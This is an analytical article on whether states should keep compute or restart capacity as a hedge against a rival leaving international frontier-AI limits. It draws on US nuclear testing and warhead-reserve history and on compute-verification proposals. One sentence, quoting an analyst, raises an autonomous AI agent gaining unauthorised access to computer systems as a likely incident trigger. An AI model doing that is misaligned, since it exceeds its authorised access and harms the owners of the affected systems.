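# Hedging and Reconstitution Capacity Against a Rival's Exit from AI Limits

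## What a hedge against exit is, and why AI agreements raise the question

A hedge against exit is capacity that a state keeps under an international agreement so that it can resume the limited activity if another party leaves. In the best-known case, the United States has cut the number of nuclear warheads it deploys while keeping spare warheads, laboratories and trained staff with which it could enlarge its forces again. The question of hedging arises for artificial intelligence because several groups of researchers now propose *AI limits*, which are international agreements that would cap or pause the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. No such agreement is known to be in force, so claims about AI hedges rest on proposals, simple models and analogies with older treaties.

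States can usually leave the treaties they sign. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed agreements from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement and found none with criteria under which the whole treaty lapses. Their exit terms mostly cover how a single state may withdraw before the treaty has reached its goal. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party may withdraw even from a treaty with no withdrawal clause if the signatories meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. North Korea has not returned to the Non-Proliferation Treaty since announcing its withdrawal, although the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. Finke also assumes, as the pessimistic case, that signatories cannot switch off one another's chips. In that case, little beyond reputation would hold a great power to an agreement.

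*Exit* here means open withdrawal, as distinct from secret cheating. Agreements often require notice before withdrawal, and Finke suggests four months for an AI agreement. If a state that never signed gets enough chips and begins to build, the signatories need to be free of the limits in time to stay ahead of it, and the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months. A four-month notice period would be fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study. Notice gives the remaining parties some warning, though a state that means to leave can prepare before giving it. Finke sees a related weakness in agreements with a fixed end date, since developers who expect the limits to lapse can spend the last months getting ready.

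### Compute, training and inference

Most proposals for AI limits work through *compute*, the processing power of the specialised chips on which AI runs. Developers *train* a model by passing very large amounts of data through a neural network and adjusting its internal numbers until its output improves. Running the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks is called *inference*. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. The size of a training run is its total number of FLOP, so a run of 10^24 FLOP takes a million billion billion steps.

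Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) build a draft treaty around this count in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They think a limit on it can be verified because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier development takes thousands of them. But a cap on FLOP does not stop progress, because algorithms and data improve. A model trained next year will probably be better than one trained today with the same number of operations, so Scher and colleagues would also restrict research.

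The most important property of the chips for hedging is that they can do both training and inference. A country that goes on using AI under an agreement, in hospitals or software firms, keeps machines that it could turn back to development. This *latent compute* has no close counterpart in a warhead store, because it earns money in the meantime. Training and inference are hard enough to tell apart that Scher and colleagues would at first give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips.

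### Two effects of the same readiness

Explaining what a hedge does requires four terms. *Breakout* is a party's move, open or secret, from the agreed limits to a forbidden capability, and *breakout time* is how long that takes once the party stops complying. *Reconstitution time* is how long a compliant party needs to resume development at full speed after deciding to respond. The *response window* is the time a party has to detect a rival's breakout and respond before losing its position.

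Suppose sides A and B have both stopped at the agreed limit. If B leaves, it needs eight months to take the lead. It spends six bringing its data centers and staff back to full work, then two training past the limit. These numbers are invented. B leaves openly, and A decides that same day to respond.

If A needs ten months to restart, B takes the lead in month eight, two months before A reaches full speed, and A then still has to catch up. This gives B a clear reason to leave, and a stronger one if a short lead can turn into a long one. Scher and colleagues think it might, because AI systems that take over AI research could produce much stronger successors within months or a few years.

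If A can restart in two months, the outcome reverses, and A reaches full speed four months before B. By leaving, B would lose the agreement and start a race with A ahead, so B does better to stay if it values the limits at all. If B breaks out in secret, A can take up to six months to notice and decide and still be at full speed when B's eight months are up. With a ten-month restart, A would reach full speed after B even if it detected the breakout and responded immediately.

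A's two-month restart capacity can look like a threat to B, because the chips and engineers that would let A respond to an exit would also let A exit first. Suppose A leaves first and B, which needs six months to restart, responds at once. If A had kept only the ten-month capacity, B would be back at full speed four months before A. With the two-month capacity, A is back four months before B. A standby data center doesn't show whether its owner plans to leave first or only to respond, and A could give the same assurances in either case.

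B would naturally respond by building its own hedge. If B also cuts its restart time to two months, it could take the lead in four months instead of eight, and the delay A can tolerate drops from six months to two. A is still better off than it was with a ten-month restart, when it could tolerate no delay, but both sides could now return to unrestricted development in two months.

### Two detailed proposals

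Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to prevent the creation of superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until someone knows how to do it safely. Their draft agreement of November 2025 would put the United States and China at the head of a coalition, with an Executive Council that the two could enlarge. States would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need no permission. The ceiling is low enough that it would have prohibited training DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24. Intelligence and police agencies would locate existing chips, and the coalition would track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent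 of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025, outside a monitored site. Enforcement would range from sanctions and visa bans to disrupting prohibited projects. The halt might last decades. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not exist and that the United States would lose its technological lead.

Former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo's research group, the AI Futures Project, published the scenario *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, in July 2026. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, Washington and Beijing strike a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarised the plan for 80,000 Hours, describe the deal as a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions, in which AI systems improve AI faster than people can follow. Each country moves its chips to "white sites" that the other's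 auditors can inspect, and auditors in the chip factories make sure that new chips go there too. According to *Introducing Plan A*, a post on team member Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, the United States could then be confident that it could see at least 98.5 percent of China's chips, and China would have similar assurance about American chips. The plan also includes terms for the stock of compute both sides would return to if the deal failed.

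The proposals differ most in what they let the parties keep building. *Plan A* allows a large expansion of data centers but tries to hold back algorithmic progress. Semafor described it as a pause of a couple of years that would still allow more than enough AI for unprecedented economic growth. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought the plan assumed the treaty would eventually collapse, so that slowing down is worthwhile only to the extent that it lets safety research get ahead. If that reading is right, the size of the compute stock when the treaty collapses matters a great deal. Another commenter, who had worked on the scenario, preferred a version that restricts the supply of compute and lets algorithms advance, and guessed that it could buy 15 to 30 years in many cases. That version would leave less compute in reserve for a race.

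### What the United States and China have agreed

The two governments have begun to talk about AI, so far about incidents and risks. On 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a bilateral channel for reporting incidents. China's State Council confirmed both the next day and called the first the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, not specifically for the machines that Scher and colleagues want to prevent.

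The channel is still mostly an idea. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computer systems in either country. He added that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents. In the same article, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations judged that September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear.

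US-China diplomacy in November added little that anyone can check. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that when Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control. The next day, Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and insisted that this had "nothing to do with competition", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

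VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement after the talks contained that understanding. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) noted on 28 November that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. Trump also told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of their content, timing or application by the two countries. The leaders' next meeting was due at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026).

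None of these steps caps training runs, chips or research, so as of early December 2026 neither country has any limits to exit from. Both are still racing. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centers abroad.

### The present gap between the two countries

How fast a restart has to be depends on how far behind the rival is when the limits take effect. Finke, citing a 2026 estimate by Emberson, puts American models around seven months ahead of those of China, the next closest state. In 2025, Scher and colleagues guessed that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

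Seven months is close to the eight that B needed in the example, and the same rough reasoning applies. Suppose that limits froze both countries where they stand and that China later left and worked at its former pace. After restarting, it would need about seven months to reach the point where the United States had stopped. An American restart that took two months would easily finish before then. One that took ten months would finish in time only if China's restart took three months or more.

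The estimate could be wrong in either direction. It compares models, but the effect of an exit would depend largely on chips. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" on chips, though he said this while defending export controls. If he is right, a Chinese breakout would take longer than seven months. But a cap on compute leaves algorithms free to improve and spread between countries, so the gap could close during the agreement without anyone leaving it. McGuire thinks China is already close enough to believe it can catch up. If the gap shrank to a month, even a two-month American restart would come too late against a rival that could resume at once.

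## How the United States has hedged in nuclear arms control

The United States first adopted a formal hedge after a pause in nuclear testing collapsed in 1961. In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to open talks on a test ban on 31 October and to suspend American tests for a year from that date, with the option to extend. The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to the talks but not to the suspension. Soviet tests continued until 3 November, and then neither country exploded a nuclear device for almost three years.

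No treaty required the pause in nuclear testing. At the end of 1959 the United States declared itself free to test again and promised only to give notice first. A few days later Khrushchev pledged that the Soviet Union would not test unless Western countries did. On 31 August 1961 Moscow announced that it would resume testing, and it did so the next day.

### The return to testing in 1961 and 1962

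William Ogle led the test division at Los Alamos, a laboratory that designs American warheads, and took part in most of what followed. Colleagues finished his detailed history, *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle, 1985), after his death. The Soviet Union exploded 45 devices in 65 days. Fourteen exceeded a megaton, the force of a million tons of TNT, and one was the largest bomb ever set off. John S. Foster Jr., who wrote the book's foreword, saw every sign of careful preparation. Soviet engineers must have been getting ready while their diplomats were still negotiating.

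The United States had meanwhile taken apart most of its test facilities in Nevada and the Pacific. The joint task force that ran the Pacific tests weakened from early 1959 and ceased to exist in 1961. The Air Force closed its permanent unit for atmospheric testing on 16 August 1961, fifteen days before the Soviet announcement.

President Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September, and the first took place in Nevada ten days later. Atmospheric tests took far longer to prepare because the government had to assemble a new task force, equip aircraft to sample radioactive clouds and obtain the use of Christmas Island in the Pacific. The first atmospheric explosions came in late April 1962, almost eight months after the first Soviet one. Foster called the return to testing "technically agonizing" and very expensive.

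Some of those eight months were spent on the decision to test rather than on reconstitution, and a better-kept test site would not have shortened that part. Time's *The Atom Decision to Test* described months of hesitation and debate at the top of the government before Kennedy settled on atmospheric tests.

The same article reported that a panel led by the physicist Hans Bethe had found the Soviet Union was catching up with the United States in many areas after its new tests. The United States had been ahead when the pause began, and this lead partly offset the harm from its slow response.

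Because the United States resumed testing second, it also suffered less diplomatic damage. In *Memorandum from Battle to Bundy, April 27*, Battle told Kennedy's national security adviser that allies had accepted the 1962 tests and that India, Indonesia and the United Arab Republic had reacted with more restraint than expected. He attributed this partly to Moscow having broken the moratorium first and to American diplomats having explained the decision in advance.

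Kennedy concluded that if the Soviet Union fooled the United States a second time, the United States would be to blame. Foster wrote in 1985 that the Soviet government could prepare elaborate tests in secret, while its own constraints kept the United States from doing the same. If he was right, the more open country has a reason to provide for its readiness in the agreement, because it cannot count on preparing quietly once it suspects the other side.

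### Test readiness since 1963

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 ended American, Soviet and British nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it on condition that the government adopt four safeguards. It would continue testing underground, keep its weapons laboratories modern and well staffed, keep the ability to resume atmospheric tests promptly, and improve its detection of other countries' tests.

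The promise about atmospheric tests, known as Safeguard C, led to a standing program. The Air Force set up a special unit in New Mexico, and Sandia National Laboratories fitted out three aircraft as flying laboratories to measure explosions. Crews and scientists practised for tests that were never held. The scientists realized they could also use the aircraft to study solar eclipses and cosmic rays, and won permission to do so. In 1965 one of the planes stayed in the total phase of an eclipse for 160 seconds.

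By 1974 the treaty looked secure, and the government severely cut the program's funding. President Ford removed the word "promptly" from the mandate, and the program ended in 1975 after twelve years. Underground testing continued, but Foster judged in 1985 that it preserved only a small fraction of the capability needed for atmospheric tests. The Atomic Energy Commission asked for Ogle's book so that anyone who had to carry out Safeguard C would have a record of how the previous return to testing had gone.

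The United States held its last underground test in 1992, and President Clinton made the moratorium indefinite in 1993. Since then, officials have measured readiness as the time between a president's order and an explosion. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Responsive Force* (2002) put that time at 24 to 36 months. General John Gordon headed the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the weapons laboratories and factories. He worried that a fault in the W76, the warhead on Trident submarine missiles, might require a test sooner. The Energy Department aimed to cut the time to about 18 months and set aside $15 million in fiscal year 2003 to begin. Ferguson, in *Nuclear Posture Review*, understood the Bush administration to want much less than a year.

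Any improvement in test readiness did not last. In *Hedging Nuclear Deterrence*, Boyd (2014), a nuclear policy analyst, used a 2011 Energy Department report to estimate that the United States would need two to three years to conduct a nuclear test, the same as in 2002. In 1961, crews who had last tested three years earlier needed ten days. Boyd doubted that even 18-month readiness would help, because the moratorium rules out a test in peacetime and a crisis grave enough to end the moratorium would probably move too fast for a test to matter.

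In October 2025, President Trump said he had ordered nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. Days later, his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the planned tests involved no nuclear explosions.

### How the warhead hedge works

A long-range missile can carry several warheads that separate in flight and strike different targets. A country can therefore reduce its deployed warheads without giving up any missiles by taking some warheads off each missile, which specialists call *downloading*. If it stores those warheads instead of dismantling them, it can load them back later, which is called *uploading*.

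The Clinton administration turned this into a policy with the slogan "lead but hedge", meaning that the United States would lead other countries in cutting nuclear forces but keep the means to reverse its cuts. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Posture Review* (1995) summarised a ten-month study whose recommendations Clinton had approved in September 1994. START II, a treaty with Russia that never took effect, would have allowed each side 3,000 to 3,500 strategic warheads, the kind carried by long-range missiles and bombers. The Pentagon planned to comply while keeping about 500 Minuteman land-based missiles with one warhead each and 14 submarines whose Trident missiles would carry fewer warheads than they could hold. It wanted this hedge because hard-liners might take power in Moscow and bring back the nuclear threat "literally overnight", and the United States had no new nuclear weapons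 in development.

In *National Security and Nuclear Weapons in the 21st Century*, Bodman and Gates (2008), then the secretaries of energy and defense, named two parts of the hedge: an inventory of non-deployed warheads and a force of missiles, submarines and bombers able to carry them. The hedge needs both, along with crews and vehicles to move the warheads and install them, a process called uploading. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Posture Review* (2003), an implementation plan, ordered the services to keep enough warheads and support equipment for an upload.

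Estimates of how quickly the United States could upload weapons differ widely. In 2002 Major General Franklin Blaisdell, who had directed the Air Force's nuclear operations, said that bombers could receive extra weapons within days. He thought submarines might take months and land-based missiles a year or so. Crews normally worked on about one land-based missile a week, or 50 a year, because each job meant moving a lot of equipment under guard. Former defense secretary William Perry told senators in 2010 that the United States could rapidly upload thousands of weapons. Boyd thought this was overstated. He cited a Pentagon handbook that said some reserve warheads would take 6 to 24 months to ready and others 24 to 60 months. Bodman and Gates also expected a significant increase to take at least a few years.

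The United States keeps warheads in storage to guard against two risks. A *technical hedge* covers the failure of a warhead type. If engineers found a serious fault in the W76, crews could replace it with another type without changing the number of deployed warheads. A *geopolitical hedge* covers a change in another country's conduct. If Russia enlarged its forces, crews could load stored warheads into the empty places on missiles, and the deployed number would rise.

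Only the geopolitical hedge resembles a reserve against a rival's exit from AI limits. However, an outside observer would struggle to tell it apart from a hedge against technical failure, because under the Pentagon's handbook the same stored warheads can serve either purpose. Even if a government honestly describes a large reserve as insurance against faulty components, its rival still has to plan for the possibility that the warheads will be put back on missiles.

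### Responsive infrastructure and the New Triad

The United States kept old warheads in reserve because it had lost the ability to make new ones. During the Cold War, Bodman and Gates explained, it kept no large inventory of spare warheads. It relied on a big deployed force and on factories that replaced each warhead type after 10 to 15 years. The plant at Rocky Flats in Colorado, which made the plutonium cores of warheads, shut down in 1989. The first President Bush halted warhead development and production in 1991 and 1992, and Clinton's test moratorium followed.

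The George W. Bush administration wanted to go back to relying on factories. Its review of December 2001 proposed a "New Triad" to replace the old one of land-based missiles, submarines and bombers. In his foreword to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Posture Review Report*, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld listed the new triad's parts as nuclear and conventional strike forces, defenses, and a revitalized defense infrastructure. This infrastructure was to be *responsive*, meaning able to repair, design, build and test weapons quickly enough to meet a new threat. Rumsfeld argued that it would let the United States reduce its arsenal and dissuade adversaries from starting an arms race.

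Gordon justified the second claim to senators by arguing that a competitor seeking a nuclear advantage would have to conclude that it could not build up faster than the United States could respond. The case for an AI hedge depends on the same comparison of speeds, and it holds only if the hedging side can actually respond as fast as claimed.

Officials did set goals for response times. Gordon's 2002 goals included starting production of new components within about three years. A complete new warhead would take about five years from the decision to begin full-scale development to the start of production, which Gordon called consistent with past programs. His successor, Linton Brooks, gave the Senate shorter deadlines in 2004. Boyd compared Brooks's goals with what the weapons complex had managed and found them slow for a policy of responsiveness, but also hard to meet.

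| Task | Gordon's goal, 2002 | Brooks's goal, 2004 | Experience, according to Boyd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a serious stockpile problem | 1 year | 1 year | Probably longer, because the warheads are spread across many sites |
| Adapt an existing warhead | Not given | 18 months | Almost 2 years for a bomb modified in the mid-1990s |
| Produce a new warhead | About 5 years | 3 to 4 years | Several years at least |
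| Prepare an underground test | About 18 months | 18 months | 2 to 3 years |

The United States worked much faster when it was building weapons continuously. Between 1945 and 1992 it produced more than 65 warhead types, or roughly one new design every nine months.

Boyd pointed out that a government must also agree that a threat exists before it orders the factories to start. In 1976 an outside panel reviewing American intelligence on the Soviet Union reached conclusions very different from the official estimates. If officials disagreed that much about a new threat, they could lose months before giving the order. If they acted on a false alarm, they might set off the arms race they feared. The factories would also give an enemy a few well-known targets, whereas the weapons they replace are spread across submarines, silos and airfields.

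Boyd collected official definitions of the new infrastructure and found them incompatible. A 2006 NNSA document defined responsiveness as understanding needs and being able to meet them "with a defined set of capabilities and capacities", a definition broad enough to fit any competent organisation. In *The New Triad*, a study from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, Frankel, Scouras and Ullrich (2009) concluded that the infrastructure leg did not yet exist. They feared that negotiators who believed in it might accept imprudently low limits on real weapons. By the time the laboratory reissued the study in 2016, officials had largely stopped using the term.

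That fear also applies to AI limits. A government that expects to restart within two months may accept terms that would be dangerous if the restart took ten, and it may learn how long a restart really takes only after its rival has left the agreement.

### Reserve warheads in exchange for factories

The Obama administration dropped the New Triad but kept the responsive infrastructure. Its 2010 review proposed that as the government restored its factories, it could stop keeping large numbers of non-deployed warheads as a technical hedge. Boyd noted that elsewhere the review applied the same proposal to the geopolitical hedge. By 2013, Assistant Defense Secretary Andrew Weber was telling senators that infrastructure would let the country meet technical and geopolitical problems "with a substantially smaller stockpile". He did not distinguish reserve warheads from deployed ones.

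The factories had to come first, and Bodman and Gates had insisted in 2008 that reserve warheads stay until the infrastructure worked. Domestic politics tied modernisation and reductions more closely together. New START, the 2010 treaty with Russia, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, and Senate Republicans demanded a pledge to modernise the weapons complex in return for ratifying it. Boyd thought the pledge gave the administration political cover for reductions and let its opponents set a condition for them. It did not guarantee that later Congresses would fund the modernisation.

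Plutonium pit production is the clearest test of whether the United States restored its warhead factories. Without pits, the cores of nuclear warheads, a country cannot make new warheads in quantity. After Rocky Flats closed, the United States produced no pits for its arsenal for almost two decades. Los Alamos spent 11 years on a replacement pit for the W88, another submarine warhead, and certified the first in 2006. From 2007, Los Alamos made about 10 a year.

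Bodman and Gates wanted a much larger interim capacity of 30 to 50 pits a year. The long-term requirement was 50 to 80, originally by about 2022. But the administration deferred a new plutonium building at Los Alamos, and in 2013 officials told Congress that the country could reach 20 a year within five years at best. Los Alamos finished the first certified pit for the new W87-1 warhead only in October 2024, by which time the law called for 80 a year by 2030. In *A New Strategic Review for a New Age* (2025), Payne, Scheber and colleagues at the National Institute for Public Policy, a research organisation that favours larger nuclear forces, judged that existing weapons would largely limit American options until the early 2030s.

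Two warhead programs also ended early. Congress stopped paying for an earth-penetrating nuclear weapon in fiscal year 2006. The Reliable Replacement Warhead was more important to the exchange. It would have been easier to manufacture than the Cold War designs and, according to its backers, would not have needed a nuclear test. Once the military had enough of the new warheads, it could have retired many of those it kept in case an older type failed. Two laboratories completed competing designs in about ten months, but Congress then refused to fund the program, and the Obama administration ended it in 2009.

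So the factories remained weak, and the government had little to offer in exchange for the reserve. An agreement to replace idle AI chips with faster production of new ones would face the same difficulty, because the stored chips would exist from the start, while the chip factories would depend on money that later governments might not provide.

### What each side can load back after New START

New START expired in February 2026, ending its limit of 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. In 2025, while urging the government to leave the treaty early, Payne and colleagues had calculated how many stored warheads the United States could add to its existing missiles and bombers. They estimated that the deployed strategic force had about 1,660 warheads. The treaty's total was lower because it counted each bomber as carrying fewer weapons than it could.

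| Part of the force | Deployed in 2025 | After a full upload |
|---|---|---|
| Trident submarine missiles | About 960 | About 1,626 |
| Minuteman land-based missiles | About 400 | About 1,000 |
| Bombers | Several hundred weapons | About 716 to 784 |

The three rows add up to about 3,340 to 3,410 warheads, roughly double the 2025 force. New START would have allowed the United States to add only 131 warheads to its missiles, though generous rules for counting bombers would have allowed a total of about 2,200 warheads. Payne and colleagues call their figures reasonable maximums. A Trident missile could reportedly hold 14 warheads, but a full load would shorten its range and force submarines to patrol smaller areas, where an enemy could find them more easily.

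Adding warheads to Trident missiles was expected to take months, and adding them to Minuteman missiles three to four years. The Minuteman estimate assumes a faster pace than Blaisdell's figure of 50 missiles a year, at which 400 missiles would take eight years. Bombers used to be the part of the hedge that could be expanded quickly, but a 2007 decision eliminated one type of nuclear cruise missile and cut the other to 528. Replacement missiles are due in 2030.

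Russia's capacity is harder to estimate. American inspectors last checked Russian forces under the treaty in March 2020, and Moscow later suspended its participation. Payne and colleagues think Russia has already had time to upload warheads, but they don't know whether it has. They also cite estimates of Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, which range from 2,000, the official American figure, to 10,000. Russia can also make new warheads. Bodman and Gates wrote in 2008 that it had kept a complete system for designing and manufacturing them in significant numbers.

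The United States therefore hedges mostly with stored warheads, and Russia with both stored warheads and working factories. New START gave each side some information about the other's deployed forces but did not let inspectors into the reserves or factories, which would matter most if the treaty ended.

### Objections from Moscow and from arms control advocates

Russia objected to stored warheads from the start of the Bush administration's policy. In January 2002 its Foreign Ministry asked for radical, verifiable and irreversible reductions, not just reductions on paper. The treaty that Bush and Vladimir Putin signed that May limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads by the end of 2012. Ferguson noted that it did not require dismantling warheads, which the Clinton administration had planned to include in an earlier proposed treaty. Payne and colleagues add that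 it set no limit on missiles and bombers, a deliberate choice meant to let the United States respond promptly if relations soured.

American arms control advocates also objected that if the United States stored its warheads instead of destroying them, Russia would do the same. Russian storage sites were less secure, so the hedge would leave more warheads vulnerable to theft.

The administration answered that the reserve was for emergencies only. J.D. Crouch, an assistant secretary of defense, said that the United States would load weapons back only after "a major change in the security environment", and that doing so would take at least weeks. Bodman and Gates added in 2008 that, of the five nuclear weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, only the United States could not build a new warhead. On this view, the reserve offset the factories that Russia had kept.

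The comparison is persuasive, but it doesn't answer the Russian objection, because warheads kept to make up for missing factories could still be returned to the missiles. Boyd reported that when critics pointed to Russia's advantage in shorter-range weapons, American officials would mention the American advantage in stored strategic weapons. Used this way, the reserve was a peacetime counterweight as well as insurance against emergencies.

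Even with the factories restored, Boyd expected adversaries to find it odd that the United States wanted the ability to rearm faster so that it could disarm further. He thought it might have to admit inspectors to its weapons plants to convince them. He also feared that if a country began rebuilding in a crisis, its adversary could respond in kind, leaving both less secure. He based this on a hypothetical case in which states have no assembled weapons, an arrangement often called virtual nuclear arsenals, and he granted that adding to a large existing arsenal would be less dramatic.

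### Which forms of readiness lasted

Stored warheads have been the most durable hedge, and they cost little to use. Payne and colleagues cite a 2020 Congressional Budget Office report, which estimated that loading them back to raise the force to 2,200 warheads would have added nothing to the Defense Department's planned spending. Reaching START II's limit of 3,500 would have had a one-time cost of about $100 million, spread over several years. These estimates exclude the money already spent on the missiles and warheads, as well as upkeep, which is becoming harder. Bodman and Gates warned that each refurbishment moves a warhead further from the tested design, until engineers may no longer be able to vouch for it without a new test.

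Officials also deliberately preserved the laboratories. Gordon explained that when the Cold War ended, the weapons budget fell by about half and officials put almost all the remaining money into science. The Stockpile Stewardship Program, which monitors and models warheads without exploding them, gave researchers work every year. The factories had no comparable work after production stopped. By 2002 the complex could not build and certify a single plutonium pit, and skilled workers were leaving and taking some production knowledge with them.

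Readiness for tests decayed even though it was cheap. The $15 million of 2003 was a small sum in a defense budget, but it protected against an event that seemed less likely each year. The atmospheric program likewise lost its funding in 1974 because the treaty looked safe, although its aircraft still worked. Restoring production would have cost far more, and Boyd argued that the money would have come from more pressing work, including caring for deployed warheads, dismantling retired ones and defending against nuclear terrorism.

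## Keeping compute in reserve

AI chips are expensive to keep idle, so the cheapest reserve of compute is one that does other work until it is needed. A data center that serves customers could switch to training fastest. Sealed chips, powered buildings without chips, and chip factories would generally take longer to bring into use, and each has its own costs and inspection problems.

### The length of a training run

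Once the chips are running, the length of a training run follows from a short formula:

training time = FLOP needed / (chips × speed per chip × share of speed achieved)

The last term accounts for the time chips in a large cluster spend waiting for data from one another. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI hardware, notes that this overhead grows with cluster size.

The largest training run for which the institute had published an estimate by September 2025 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. An Nvidia H100 can perform roughly 10^15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If the run achieves 40 percent of that speed, 100,000 such chips would finish it in about 145 days. With 400,000 chips it would take about 36 days, or somewhat longer if the larger cluster is less efficient.

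A strict agreement would set its limit far below that size. Under the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in the draft by Scher and colleagues, the same 100,000 chips would reach the limit in about seven hours, and 1,000 chips would reach it in 29 days. The 16 H100s that the draft lets anyone keep outside a monitored site would take about five years. Breaking such an agreement therefore takes very little compute, but a hedge is meant for catching up with a rival that has returned to the largest runs, which takes a great deal.

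### Data centers that serve customers

The operator of a working data center has already done the slow work of securing power, constructing the building and installing the chips. To start a training run, it has to stop its customers' jobs or move them elsewhere, load the training software and data, and make sure enough chips have fast connections to one another. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* explains that developers already use the same fleets for research, training and serving customers. Switching to training should therefore take days or weeks, unless the site needs rewiring.

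Companies already reassign very large sites by contract. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis built for Elon Musk's xAI, and part of its successor, Colossus 2. The price was up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Colossus 1 has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s. On the assumptions above, it could finish the 5 × 10^26 run in 48 days.

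Some chips would add less to a reserve than their number suggests. Huawei designed one version of its Ascend 950 for the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's request, and gave it slower memory because China is short of fast memory. A country whose customers relied on such chips would probably have a weaker reserve for training than for inference.

This reserve costs its owner nothing to keep because customers pay for it, but the owner loses those sales when it switches the compute to another use. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) estimate in *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, that a 100-megawatt site with current Nvidia chips earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. Taking it over for a 145-day run would give up almost $1 billion in sales.

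Inspectors could easily find most large data centers, but they would struggle to tell what the chips were doing. Epoch AI's public database *AI data centers* uses satellite images and permits to track 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute. Satellite images show little difference between a site used to train models and one used to answer customers' questions.

Researchers have proposed several ways to tell the two apart. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes first excluding hardware that could not support a large training run, such as personal computers, and then checking the rest. For those checks, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that would produce a receipt for each job. If the permitted jobs added up to the site's full capacity, none would be left for a forbidden run. *Fingerprinting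 All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) focuses instead on the connection between a cluster and the outside world, so that inspectors need not trust the chips. These methods might reveal a switch to training, but they would not slow it down.

### Chips under seal

A party could instead switch chips off and let inspectors seal them. To use them again, it would have to break the seals, restore power and test the machines. If the chips were in a warehouse, crews would also have to install them. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, reported in May 2025 that it took about three months to start earning income from newly delivered hardware. By late 2025 this had fallen to "within weeks". Chips left cabled in their racks should restart sooner.

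Idle chips cost almost as much as working ones. Bank of America estimates that chips, servers and other computing equipment account for about 80 percent of the money spent on a data center. Switching them off does not recover that money, though it saves electricity, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues put at less than 10 percent of an American site's annual revenue. They also cite an estimate by New Street Research, an investment firm, that the equipment loses about seven times as much value each year as its electricity costs. No company would choose to hold such a reserve, so a government would have to buy the chips or pay their owners to leave them unused.

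Sealed chips are the easiest reserve to inspect. Inspectors can count them, put them in tamper-proof enclosures and watch them with cameras. A broken seal also gives an earlier and clearer warning than a change in the jobs running at a busy data center.

But inspectors can seal only the chips they know about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests looking for hidden data centers in suppliers' records and in satellite or infrared images. Inspectors could also compare buildings with their plans, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does, in case an extra room holds undeclared chips. These methods would be less effective against underwater sites and developers who train a model across many small clusters.

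### Powered sites without chips

A party could also keep a finished building with cooling and a power connection but no chips. This would be much cheaper than keeping one with chips, since the building and its electrical and cooling systems account for only about 20 percent of the total cost. Before training could start, the owner would have to get chips and install them. By default, Epoch AI assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, for fitting out the interior, installing the racks and connecting the network. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* assumes three months to fill a completed building with servers at the Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia.

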